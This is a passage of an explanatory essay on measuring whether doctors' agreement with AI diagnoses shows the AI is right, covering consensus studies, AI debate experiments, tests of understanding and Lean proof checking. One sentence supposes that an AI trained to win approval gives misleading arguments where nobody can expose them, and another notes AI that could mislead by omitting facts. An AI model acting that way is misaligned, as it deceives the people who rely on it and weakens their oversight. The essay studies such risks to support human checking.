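People do not discount overlapping opinions nearly enough. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked participants to estimate the calories in foods such as a bowl of rice, then let them revise their estimates after seeing three other people's. On half the trials, the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they were the ones closest to the participant's own first estimate, which participants were told on screen.

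People became more confident after seeing estimates close to their own, but not after seeing random ones. According to the excerpts in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*, they were also more willing to bet on their final answers after seeing similar estimates (58% of the time, compared with 42%). But Yaniv and colleagues reported that people's final answers were more accurate after they saw random estimates.

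Suppose, for example, that a bowl of rice has 300 calories and someone guesses 200. Three random estimates might be 150, 280 and 420, and averaging them with her guess gives about 263. Three estimates chosen for being close to hers might be 190, 205 and 210, which would leave her average at about 201. The random estimates bring her closer to the truth, even though they disagree more, because their errors partly cancel, while the similar ones mostly repeat her error.

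The similar estimates were also close to the person's own answer, so either the agreement or the closeness could have raised her confidence. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, later added a condition in which the advisers agreed with each other but not with her. They found that confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to her first answer. At the clinic, a doctor may become surest when colleagues repeat what she already thought, so the director shouldn't take her added confidence as a sign that they contributed anything.

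People can notice repetition if there is enough of it. In Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues' *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), people read mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. Some saw posts that each cited a different expert, while others saw posts from different news outlets that all cited the same expert. Confidence rose in both groups over the first three of these posts, but over the next six it kept rising only in the group reading about new experts. A clinic will rarely have that many opinions on one patient. If two or three doctors agree after reading the same AI's argument, the number of opinions is in the range where people in the study treated repetition of one expert much like confirmation by new ones.

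### Advice from several AIs

A clinic could also consult several AIs and show each doctor all their answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in Japan. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They answered each question, saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the questions.

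Three AIs helped people more than one AI did on the income and dating questions, by about 3 and 4 percentage points respectively. The difference on the reoffending questions was not statistically significant, and final accuracy was not significantly higher with five AIs than with one on any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. People with three AIs were right about 74% of the time on the income questions, their best task. The AIs were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many of their mistakes.

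Tsuchiya and Baba also report how people with three AIs responded when the majority contradicted their first answer. The last column is calculated from those rates.

| Task and advice | Switched to a right majority | Switched to a wrong majority | Ratio for a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all three agreed | 90% | 79% | 1.14 |
| Income, two against one | 46% | 40% | 1.15 |
| Reoffending, all three agreed | 54% | 58% | 0.93 |
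| Reoffending, two against one | 31% | 25% | 1.24 |
| Dating, all three agreed | 59% | 68% | 0.87 |
| Dating, two against one | 37% | 35% | 1.06 |

Unanimous AIs made people roughly twice as likely to switch, whether the AIs were right or wrong. Dividing the switch rate when the majority was right by the rate when it was wrong gives only rough ratios, since the rates are averages of each person's own rates and unanimous errors were fairly rare. But none of the ratios is far from 1, so a switch was almost no evidence that the majority was right.

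The AIs' unanimity was still some evidence, because they were more often right when they all agreed. The director should count it once, when setting the odds before the doctor answers. If the doctor then switches because three AIs agree, her switch mostly repeats that evidence, and counting it again would make the diagnosis look better supported than it is.

A single dissenting AI in a panel of five made people less willing to follow the majority on the reoffending and dating questions, but it did not improve their judgment. On the reoffending questions, they switched to a correct majority answer 68% of the time when all five AIs agreed and 35% of the time when one dissented. When the AIs split three to two, their advice did not improve accuracy, and several people said the disagreement confused them. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational style made no significant difference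 to accuracy or to how often people followed them.

### Voting and discussion after a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of groups judging AI arguments. Its 507 human judges considered pairs of statements about science and technology, one true and one false. One pair was about whether, in the 1970s, the American government banned supersonic passenger flight or paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. About half the judges started with a false belief about the wider topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

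Judges chose a statement, rated their confidence, and then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one side. Then they chose again. Some then discussed the question for three to ten minutes in an online chat, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator.

| Procedure | Judges | Right at the start | Right after the AI's arguments | Right after discussion |
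|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one side | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | No discussion |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | No discussion |
| Debate, then discussion | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |

Most people who changed their answer after a debate changed it to the correct one. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the true statement, while four of the 38 who were right switched to the false one. After talking to a single AI, 16 of the 39 who were wrong corrected their answer, and 18 of the 41 who were right abandoned theirs. Yet average confidence rose by 16 points out of 100 after talking to one AI and by only 10 after a debate. A separate group, who read a debate and then judged a different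 claim about the same topic, were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Voting itself accounts for little of the reported gain in accuracy. Carro and colleagues put the gain at nearly 20 points for both majority voting and voting weighted by confidence, but they compare votes before the debate with votes after it, so the gain includes the effect of the debate. In a similar pool of judges, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Compared with that figure, majority voting added about one point and weighting by confidence about four, a difference of only two of the 72 groups. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the members never met.

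If three independent judges are each right 61.3% of the time, their majority should be right 66.7% of the time, or in 48 of 72 groups. The actual number was 45, a gap that chance could explain. Shared beliefs made a far larger difference, because voting doesn't correct a misconception that the voters share. The majority was right in 30 of the 36 groups where most members had started with a true belief about the wider topic, but in only 15 of the 36 where most had started with a false one.

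Weighting votes by confidence makes sense if confident people are more often right, and in this experiment they were. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. But Koriat (2008) found that confidence follows the popular answer more than the correct one. More confident people are more often right on questions that most people get right, but more often wrong on questions that most people get wrong. Weighted voting could therefore do the most harm when the clinic most needs protection, which is when an AI's error looks right to nearly everyone.

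Discussion changed few minds and did not improve accuracy. Afterwards, six people had switched from the false statement to the true one and seven had switched the other way. Among those who began with a false belief about the topic, accuracy stayed at 48% while average confidence rose from 63 to 68. They had all just read the same debate, so they may have had little left to tell each other. After discussion with two AIs, one on each side, people's accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, but this change was also not significant.

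The same researchers also ran panels of AI judges, but those results are not evidence about people. They gave each judge a true or false background belief in its instructions. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (26% compared with 18% in panels of three), though the difference was not significant after the researchers allowed for confidence. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven from 58% to 64%. The researchers varied models and personas together, so it isn't clear which helped.

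### When discussion spreads the right answer

For some problems, talking works far better than voting. The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other"? Many people choose E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, and nothing behind the 4 could.

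Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, cite a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil in which 70% to 80% of people solved a reasoning task after discussing it in small groups. Only 10% to 20% usually solve it alone. Majority voting could not produce this improvement, because if 15% of people can solve a problem, a majority of a group of five will have the right answer only about 3% of the time. But 56% of such groups will contain at least one person who has the answer, and if that person can convince the others, the whole group will be right, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

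To test whether arguments or confidence persuade people, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris three puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. Each student answered and explained why, then read a short printed argument from another student, with no sign of how confident that student was. When the argument contradicted their answer, 45% of those who were wrong switched to the right answer, and nobody who was right switched to a wrong one. In later experiments with groups of adults and of ten-year-olds, the member with the right answer nearly always persuaded the others, even when someone else was more confident.

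This seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people followed a chatbot's wrong answers to similar puzzles about 73% of the time. The results probably differ because of what people had done before they saw the argument. The Paris students had already worked out an answer and defended it, and hardly anyone gets five cents for the ball without understanding why. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before working anything out. They may also have trusted a chatbot more than an unnamed student.

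So a provable answer isn't enough. Everyone must accept the rules that prove it, as they do in arithmetic and logic, so that people who couldn't find the answer can still recognise it. Somebody in the group must also understand the proof and have the time and willingness to explain it. When these conditions fail, people can end up following the most confident member, even in mathematics. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that person's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. In another study, people who were alone in having the right answer tended to keep quiet when they weren't sure of it.

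Some medical questions nearly meet the conditions. If the AI has recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug, one doctor who spots the misplaced decimal point can show it to the others in seconds. But nobody in the room can prove whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is an infection or a tumour, so the most senior or most confident doctor may prevail. Carro and colleagues' judges were in a similar position, because they couldn't look anything up and reasoning alone can't establish what American aviation policy was in the 1970s.

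### Running a panel at the clinic

The director should collect every doctor's answer before any of them talk, ideally once before they see the AI's diagnosis and once after. The doctors can then discuss the case, which is most useful when someone can point to a fact or calculation that the others can check. A lone dissenter who has written down their answer may also be less likely to keep quiet, especially if the director begins by asking dissenters for their reasons.

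Varying the advice makes shared errors easier to detect. Half the panel could see one AI's diagnosis and argument, and the other half those of an AI from a different developer. If a misleading argument convinces only the doctors who read it, the panel will split according to which AI they saw, and the director will know to check the arguments. Some doctors could also work without any AI. These changes don't remove errors caused by the case itself, and such cases often misled Berger and colleagues' independent second judges too.

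The clinic can treat the panel as a single reviewer and measure its likelihood ratio directly, so the director doesn't need to assume anything about independence. Suppose panels of three doctors review old cases that have laboratory results. If each doctor accepts 95% of right diagnoses and 70% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, all three will accept 86% of right diagnoses and 34% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.5. If the panels instead unanimously accept 90% and 60%, the ratio is 1.5, only slightly higher than the 1.36 for one doctor. The money for the two extra doctors might then be better spent on a laboratory test.

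The panel's report should give the votes at each stage, how many doctors saw which AI's argument, and what the dissenters said. "The panel agreed with the AI" could describe 19 doctors out of 20 who accepted the diagnosis separately, or eight who did so and twelve who changed their minds during the meeting. In the earlier example with twenty reviewers, a right diagnosis would usually get about 19 votes and an ordinary wrong one about six. Eight votes before the discussion would therefore be strong evidence that the AI was wrong. If the other twelve switched because someone produced a test result, the director can check it. If nobody can say why they switched, the first vote is probably better evidence than the final one.

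## Testing whether a person understood or gave in

A doctor who has changed her diagnosis from pneumonia to the AI's diagnosis of tuberculosis can usually give a reason, but the director can't tell from that whether she understood the case or gave in. The director can find out more by testing her afterwards. The table lists six possible tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test after the doctor agrees | What a pass suggests | How a misled doctor could pass |
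|---|---|---|
| She explains the diagnosis in her own words | She took in the reasons as well as the answer | She repeats the AI's faulty argument |
| She names a finding that would show the diagnosis is wrong | She knows what the diagnosis predicts | She gives a textbook answer, such as a negative culture |
| She diagnoses a similar patient without the AI | She learned something she can use | She applies a false rule that happens to fit the new patient |
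| She hears a good argument for another diagnosis and keeps her answer | She can see why the argument fails | She is stubborn, or the AI has already given her a reply |
| She answers again some weeks later | She wasn't just tired or eager to finish | She still holds the false belief |
| She acts on the diagnosis at some cost to herself | She really believes it | She sincerely believes something false |

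A doctor who was sincerely persuaded of the wrong diagnosis could pass all six tests. The director therefore needs to know how often misled doctors pass, and can find out by giving the tests to doctors who accepted planted errors.

### What a pass is worth

A diagnosis that the clinic's doctors accept has an 84% chance of being right. Passing a test changes that figure according to a second likelihood ratio:

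ratio for a pass = pass rate after accepting a right diagnosis / pass rate after accepting a wrong one

The pass rates below are invented. The last two columns start from the 84%.

| Test | Pass rate, right diagnosis | Pass rate, wrong diagnosis | Ratio for a pass | Chance the AI is right after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains in her own words | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 86% | 73% |
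| Names what would show it wrong | 70% | 50% | 1.40 | 88% | 77% |
| Fresh case, marked against the AI's answer | 70% | 65% | 1.08 | 85% | 82% |
| Fresh case, marked against laboratory results | 60% | 25% | 2.40 | 93% | 74% |
| Keeps her answer after a counter-argument | 85% | 60% | 1.42 | 88% | 67% |
| Gives the same answer weeks later | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 86% | 78% |
| Acts at a cost | 75% | 50% | 1.50 | 89% | 73% |

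In this example, doctors pass the explanation test most often, but a pass adds only two points because misled doctors usually pass too. The fresh case marked against laboratory results is much harder to pass, and a pass adds nine points. If the clinic marks the same case against the AI's own answer, the test is almost useless because a doctor who has learned the AI's mistake gets credit for repeating it.

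The director shouldn't multiply the ratios for a doctor who passes several tests, because an articulate doctor will tend to do well at both explaining a diagnosis and naming what would refute it, whether or not she is right. Counting how many misled doctors pass the same combination of tests is safer. The 14 wrong diagnoses that the clinic's doctors accepted are too few to estimate that rate well. With 100 planted errors, of which doctors accept 70, a measured pass rate of 50% would have a 95% interval of about 38% to 62%.

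### Recognising a good answer and finding one

An explanation test works best if the doctor can't see the AI's argument while she writes her explanation. The person marking it shouldn't know which diagnosis was right, since even a poor explanation of a right answer can look convincing. The marker could check whether each reason she gives appears in the patient's record and whether it favours her diagnosis over the alternatives.

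Even a good explanation may show only that the doctor can follow an answer once she has seen it. A study of chess grandmasters shows how far following an answer can be from finding it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to extract ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person. The researchers searched the program's internal calculations for patterns more typical of its own games than of human games, and kept only those they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero.

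*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the later journal version, reports an experiment in which four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn these ideas. Each grandmaster first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them without being told the underlying ideas. They then faced new positions that illustrated the same ideas.

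All four grandmasters improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions at the start (25%) and in 24 of 51 new positions at the end (47%). The largest gain was from none out of 12 to five, and the smallest was from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. They called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", but missed more than half of the new positions. If the researchers had only asked whether AlphaZero's solutions made sense, they would have greatly overestimated how much the grandmasters could use.

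The paper calls this a proof of concept. The new positions may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for stranger moves. The experiment can't rule out either explanation because it had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. It also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's results show how strong it is, but a clinic that marked doctors this way would be assuming that its AI was right.

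### Help that disappears with the AI

A larger trial shows why people have to solve the fresh problem without the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. In each session, they solved practice problems and then took an exam alone. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some with only their notes and textbook.

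Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48%, but those students did 17% worse on the exam than students who had practised without AI. A version designed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the harm, though it didn't raise exam grades either. Students often asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and copied them. They didn't notice that they were learning less, so neither their own impressions nor their practice grades would have revealed the problem.

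AI help doesn't always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who could use AI while learning a new topic scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests, partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The gain was still there a week later. The effect therefore seems to depend heavily on how people use the AI, so the clinic can't assume that its doctors will learn from it or that they will lose skill.

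The way an AI explains itself can also affect what people learn. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2024), 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters with different goals and abilities. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without a simulated AI, and then five more alone. An ordinary explanation covered why the AI had chosen an exercise, while a contrastive one covered why that exercise was better than the one people would probably have picked, for example why running is better than Pilates for someone who wants to lose weight.

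People who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% of the final questions right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had the AI, after adjusting for starting scores. The contrastive explanations had therefore taught people something they could use on their own, at least for a few minutes.

But this did not help them catch the AI's mistakes. The simulated AI was wrong on four of the 14 questions, and people followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. The accuracy figures imply that they accepted about three-quarters of its right suggestions, so they were only about 1.3 times as likely to accept a right suggestion as a wrong one. This may be partly because, when the AI was wrong, the contrastive explanation compared its answer with an even worse one. The same could happen in a clinic if an AI explained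 why a patient had tuberculosis rather than bronchitis when the patient had lung cancer. The doctor could learn a true and useful difference between the first two diseases and still accept the wrong diagnosis.

### False lessons carry over too

People can also repeat an AI's mistakes on new problems. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify simulated tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to which of two colours was more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of colours.

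In the first experiment, people using the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples, compared with 0.7 for people working alone. In a later experiment, people lost the AI's help after the first 60 samples but kept making the same mistakes it had made. Everyone had learned the correct rule beforehand and could see the colours, so these mistakes were fairly easy to avoid.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that telling people about possible errors made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias, but people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who had never had its help. They also cite a case study in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions, apparently without intending to.

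The clinic's choice of fresh cases therefore matters as much as the answer key. Suppose the AI has led a doctor to think that any shadow in the upper lung means active tuberculosis. If the new patient has such a shadow and does have active tuberculosis, the doctor will get the right answer from the wrong rule. A better test would add a second patient whose shadow is an old scar that hasn't changed for six years. A doctor who understands the difference should diagnose both patients correctly, while the misled doctor will probably get the second one wrong.

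The new case should also differ from the original in more than surface details like the patient's name. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* similarly asked some judges about a related subtopic after a debate. If the new case differs too much, though, a doctor may fail because she lacks some other knowledge. Testing doctors who already knew the original answer would show how much of the failure rate comes from such gaps.

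### Counter-arguments and delays

A doctor who gave in to one fluent argument may well give in to the next. The director can test for this by having an AI argue for lung cancer after the doctor has accepted a diagnosis of tuberculosis. This differs from a debate because the doctor has already committed to an answer, and the aim is to learn how firmly that answer rests on the evidence.

The counter-arguments have to be equally good for right and wrong diagnoses. If the clinic writes careful objections to its planted errors and weak ones to everything else, doctors will appear very good at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. To prevent this, the same AI could write every objection, under the same word limit, without being told which diagnoses are wrong.

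A doctor can keep her answer because she understands it or because she dislikes changing her mind, so her reply to an objection is better evidence of understanding than whether she holds firm. For example, "The shadow was already there six years ago" answers an objection, while "I still think it's tuberculosis" only repeats her diagnosis. But misled doctors will sometimes have good-sounding replies too, particularly if the AI has already raised an objection and dismissed it. A doctor who understood the case may also be persuaded by a skilful false argument, as many confident people were in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The pass rates of doctors who understood and doctors who were misled will therefore differ less than one might hope.

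Asking the person again after a few weeks removes some of the pressure of the original conversation. A doctor who agreed because she was tired, or because the AI's argument was fresh in her mind, may return to her first view. But she may also have forgotten a good reason, so changing her answer doesn't prove that she gave in.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested whether a change in belief carried over to other conspiracy theories after a delay. In the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025, people who believed conspiracy theories about these events talked with an AI that argued against them. Their belief fell compared with that of people who discussed something else or read a fact sheet. One to two months later, some analyses also found lower belief in other conspiracy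 theories, but others did not.

The AI in these experiments always argued against the conspiracy theories, so the results can't show whether false lessons would fade faster than true ones. The director needs that comparison before treating a lasting belief as a sign of truth. The clinic also has to keep the doctor from learning the correct answer during the delay. If she sees the laboratory culture result after three weeks, her answer in the fourth week doesn't show what she understood in the first. Using old cases from patients she never treated would avoid this.

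### Changing a decision without rating the advice higher

People's opinions of an AI's advice, though easier to collect, may not show whether they gave in to it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, September 2026) reported a case in which people's decisions did not match their opinions of the advice. The researchers asked 240 American adults with stock-market experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Participants had real market data and arguments for and against each company, and several rankings were defensible.

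An AI then argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned, regardless of what the participant had chosen. It gave everyone the same evidence about the companies, but for half the participants it tied the argument to facts about their lives, such as their age, job, income and values. Afterwards, 59.2% of people who heard the tailored argument changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Matching the AI's conversational style to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

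Those who heard the tailored argument felt more influenced by the AI, but they didn't rate its ranking as significantly more correct (5.42 out of 7, compared with 5.38 for the others). Their confidence in their own ranking rose by 5.8 points out of 100, compared with 8.4 for the others, but this difference wasn't significant either.

The ratings don't establish that people gave in, though it looks that way because they changed a reasoned judgement without apparently thinking better of the advice. People rated the AI's correctness only once, after the conversation, so nobody knows whether their opinion of its ranking had risen. Both groups rated it fairly highly, and confidence rose in both. Many people in each group may have come to think the AI was right.

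Some may also have had a good reason to change. An AI can fairly point out to someone who plans to retire in five years that a risky company suits them less than it would suit a 25-year-old. They have learned nothing new about the company, and needn't think the AI's ranking is correct for everybody, but they have understood something relevant to the choice.

The way the researchers assigned the rankings is better evidence that people gave in than the ratings are. The AI had to connect every reply to the person's life whichever ranking it was defending, and tailoring still moved people towards that ranking. At least some of them were probably responding more to the personal connection than to whether the ranking suited them. The researchers could have tested this by presenting an equally tailored argument for a different ranking to everyone who switched. A person who switched again but couldn't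 say what was wrong with the first argument would look much more like someone who had given in.

People who started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it but rated it as less correct. Rahman, Cowan and Desai take this as a sign that scepticism differs from resistance. However, the measurements would produce part of this pattern anyway, because people who already agreed with the AI couldn't move closer to its ranking and had an obvious reason to rate it as correct.

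Other self-reports are also poor guides to understanding. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, how competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

### Compliance and private acceptance

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance (going along with others outwardly) from private acceptance (coming to believe what they say). In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing several others give it. They made this mistake much less often when they could write their answers privately, which means that much of their agreement was compliance.

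Muzafer Sherif had found something closer to private acceptance in the 1930s. He asked people in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light moved. Their estimates converged when they judged in groups, and they kept to the group's estimate when they later judged alone. The light's motion was an illusion, so the estimate they had sincerely accepted was wrong.

A doctor who enters "tuberculosis" only because she fears a lawsuit if she contradicts the AI is complying. A doctor who trusts the AI and now believes the patient has tuberculosis has privately accepted the diagnosis. If she doesn't understand why it is right, she has still given in, even though she would answer the same way in private, a month later or under oath. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's mistakes after they no longer had its help, which suggests that they had accepted a false rule or at least formed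 a habit.

Seeing whether people will act on a recommendation when they could lose something is a good way to detect compliance, since they are less likely to risk a loss for a belief they only pretend to hold. Rahman, Cowan and Desai's participants invested no money, and some might have gone back to their original ranking if they had been required to invest. But people also act on bad advice they believe. The paper cites a survey of Americans who had followed financial advice from AI, in which nearly a third said it had hurt their finances.

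At the clinic, the burden of the test must fall on the doctor, not the patient. She could stake part of a small bonus on the laboratory result, or agree to defend the diagnosis at the weekly case meeting. It would be indefensible to start a patient on months of tuberculosis drugs to find out whether the doctor means what she says.

### Choosing tests for the clinic

The clinic can't run all six tests on every agreement. It could ask every doctor who switches to the AI's diagnosis to explain why and to name a finding that would change her mind, which should take a minute or two. A random sample of those doctors could then diagnose, without the AI, an old case in which the AI's typical mistake would lead to the wrong answer. The more time-consuming tests are worth keeping only if a trial with planted errors shows that misled doctors fail them much more often than other doctors do.

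The finding that a doctor names can be more useful than her result on the test. If it would come from a scan that nobody has ordered, the director can order one, and will learn more about the patient's lungs from it than from any further test of the doctor.

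## Judging recommendations that have no known right answer

The clinic can test its doctors because a laboratory culture eventually shows who had tuberculosis. Many recommendations have no such answer key, and what the director can do instead depends on why it is missing:

- The AI predicts that a patient will stop taking her drugs within six months. The clinic will learn the answer, but not yet.
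- The AI blames an illness on a rare drug reaction that no test can confirm. There is a right answer, but nobody at the clinic can check it.
- The AI recommends giving the only isolation room to a young mother instead of an 85-year-old man. People disagree about whether any fact settles this, apart from what thoughtful people would conclude.

### Waiting for the outcome

With forecasts, the director can record whether the doctor agreed and calculate the likelihood ratio once the outcomes are known. Liu and colleagues did this with two-week weather forecasts. This is harder with six-month forecasts, because the developer may replace the AI before the director knows how well the doctors judged it.

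Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose the clinic sends a nurse every day to each patient whom both the AI and the doctor expect to stop treatment. If the visits work, those patients finish treatment, and the forecasts that doctors agreed with look worse than the ones they rejected. A clinic with too few nurses to visit everyone could choose by lottery who gets visits, then test the forecasts on the patients who don't.

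Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome can't refute "a 70% chance". The Brier score grades such a forecast by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that a patient will stop treatment scores 0.09 if she stops and 0.49 if she continues. If the forecasts that doctors endorsed score better on average than those they doubted, their agreement was probably informative, although they may just have endorsed the forecasts for patients whose outcomes were easy to predict.

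### Carrying a ratio over from questions with answers

When a recommendation can never be checked, the director can measure the likelihood ratio on questions that can be checked and assume that it holds for the rest. At the clinic, agreement raises the probability that a diagnosis is right from 80% to 84%. But suppose the AI is right only half the time about illnesses that no test can confirm. Even if the likelihood ratio is still 1.36 for these illnesses, agreement raises the probability only from 50% to 58%. Most of the error in assuming 84% would come from the AI's lower accuracy on these illnesses, which the director can't measure either.

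The ratio will probably fall too. It was only about 1.18 on the harder half of the clinic's cases, which would lower the 58% to 54%. Doctors reject a wrong diagnosis when they know something that conflicts with it, and they tend to know least about illnesses that nobody can confirm. The AI's mistakes may also be of a different kind. Developers can fix the mistakes people notice, so the rest will tend to be ones people miss. And if training has rewarded the AI for winning approval, misleading arguments will work best where nobody can expose them.

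One precaution is to sort the checkable questions by difficulty and use the ratio from the hardest group. If the ratio falls steadily as questions get harder, even the hardest group's ratio is probably too high. Another precaution is to test people on questions that they can't check but specialists can, which researchers call sandwiching. Recchia and colleagues did this by asking freelancers about surgery and Lojban. Sandwiching reproduces the reviewers' ignorance, but not cases where specialists don't know the answer either.

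### A limit that needs no answer key

Even without knowing any right answers, the director can sometimes show that agreement is worth very little. On a question with two possible answers, A and B, the AI argues for A to one randomly chosen group of doctors and for B to another. Let *a* be the share of the first group who accept A, and *b* the share of the second group who accept B. Then:

likelihood ratio if A is right = a / b

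likelihood ratio if B is right = b / a

If 80% accept A and 70% accept B, the ratio is 1.14 if A is right and 0.88 if B is right. The director doesn't know which is right, but in both cases agreement is almost no evidence that the answer is right. For a set of questions, the highest ratio the doctors could have achieved is the sum of the higher acceptance rates divided by the sum of the lower ones. With few doctors per question, chance differences will make this limit too high.

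The test can't show that agreement is good evidence of correctness, because its result depends on which answer is right. If 90% of doctors accept A and 30% accept B, they accept the right answer three times as often as the wrong one if A is right, but only a third as often if they share a misconception and B is right. The test also assumes that the AI argues as well for an assigned answer as for its own.

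### Splitting a claim into parts

A doctor who can't judge an AI's whole theory about a drug reaction may still be able to check parts of it, such as when the patient started the drug and whether her symptoms eased when she stopped. This works best for arguments with few steps. If an argument has 20 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an error that the doctor misses, the chance that no error gets past the doctor is about 82%. If the chance per step is 5%, that falls to 36%.

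The parts, taken together, also have to support the conclusion. Costello and colleagues' AI could promote conspiracy theories with accurate facts by leaving out other facts, so someone also has to check for what is missing.

### A proof that didn't depend on its readers

An independent checker avoids these problems if its verdict doesn't depend on how convincing the AI is. Mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language with a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from what came before. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the refutation came with a Lean proof.

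The 1999 hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n). Divided by *n*, this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*.

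Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow accepted the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, but said he had not verified the proof himself. He could point to the Lean proof, a separate paper from Anthropic and simpler follow-up proofs by two other researchers. That evidence was enough without his agreement, which added little to it.

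Mathematicians have often had less evidence to judge by. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he had given up on fully understanding some famous proofs, and that people sometimes have to trust the authors and other readers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that the correctness of the research-level proofs its AI wrote was hard to establish without expert review.

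A reliable checker can outweigh almost any amount of agreement. Suppose it accepts 99% of correct proofs and one in 10,000 incorrect ones, so a correct proof is 9,900 times as likely to pass. A proof that had a 10% chance of being correct would then have a 99.9% chance after passing. If people were 1.36 times as likely to agree with a correct proof as with an incorrect one, their agreement would raise the same 10% to 13%.

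People still have to confirm that the computer checked the right claim. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a post from the Xena Project about 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture proves only a corollary. Reading a theorem's statement is much easier than reading its proof, but it still requires understanding the subject.

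A proof can also be checked without giving anyone insight. Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student he worked through every step of a difficult proof but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

Few fields have a way to check answers as good as the proof checker Lean. Software tests, repeated experiments and laboratory measurements are partial substitutes, because their results can contradict an AI's claim however well the AI argues for it. A second AI is a weaker substitute, since it may share the first one's mistakes.

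### Whether considered judgement can make an answer right

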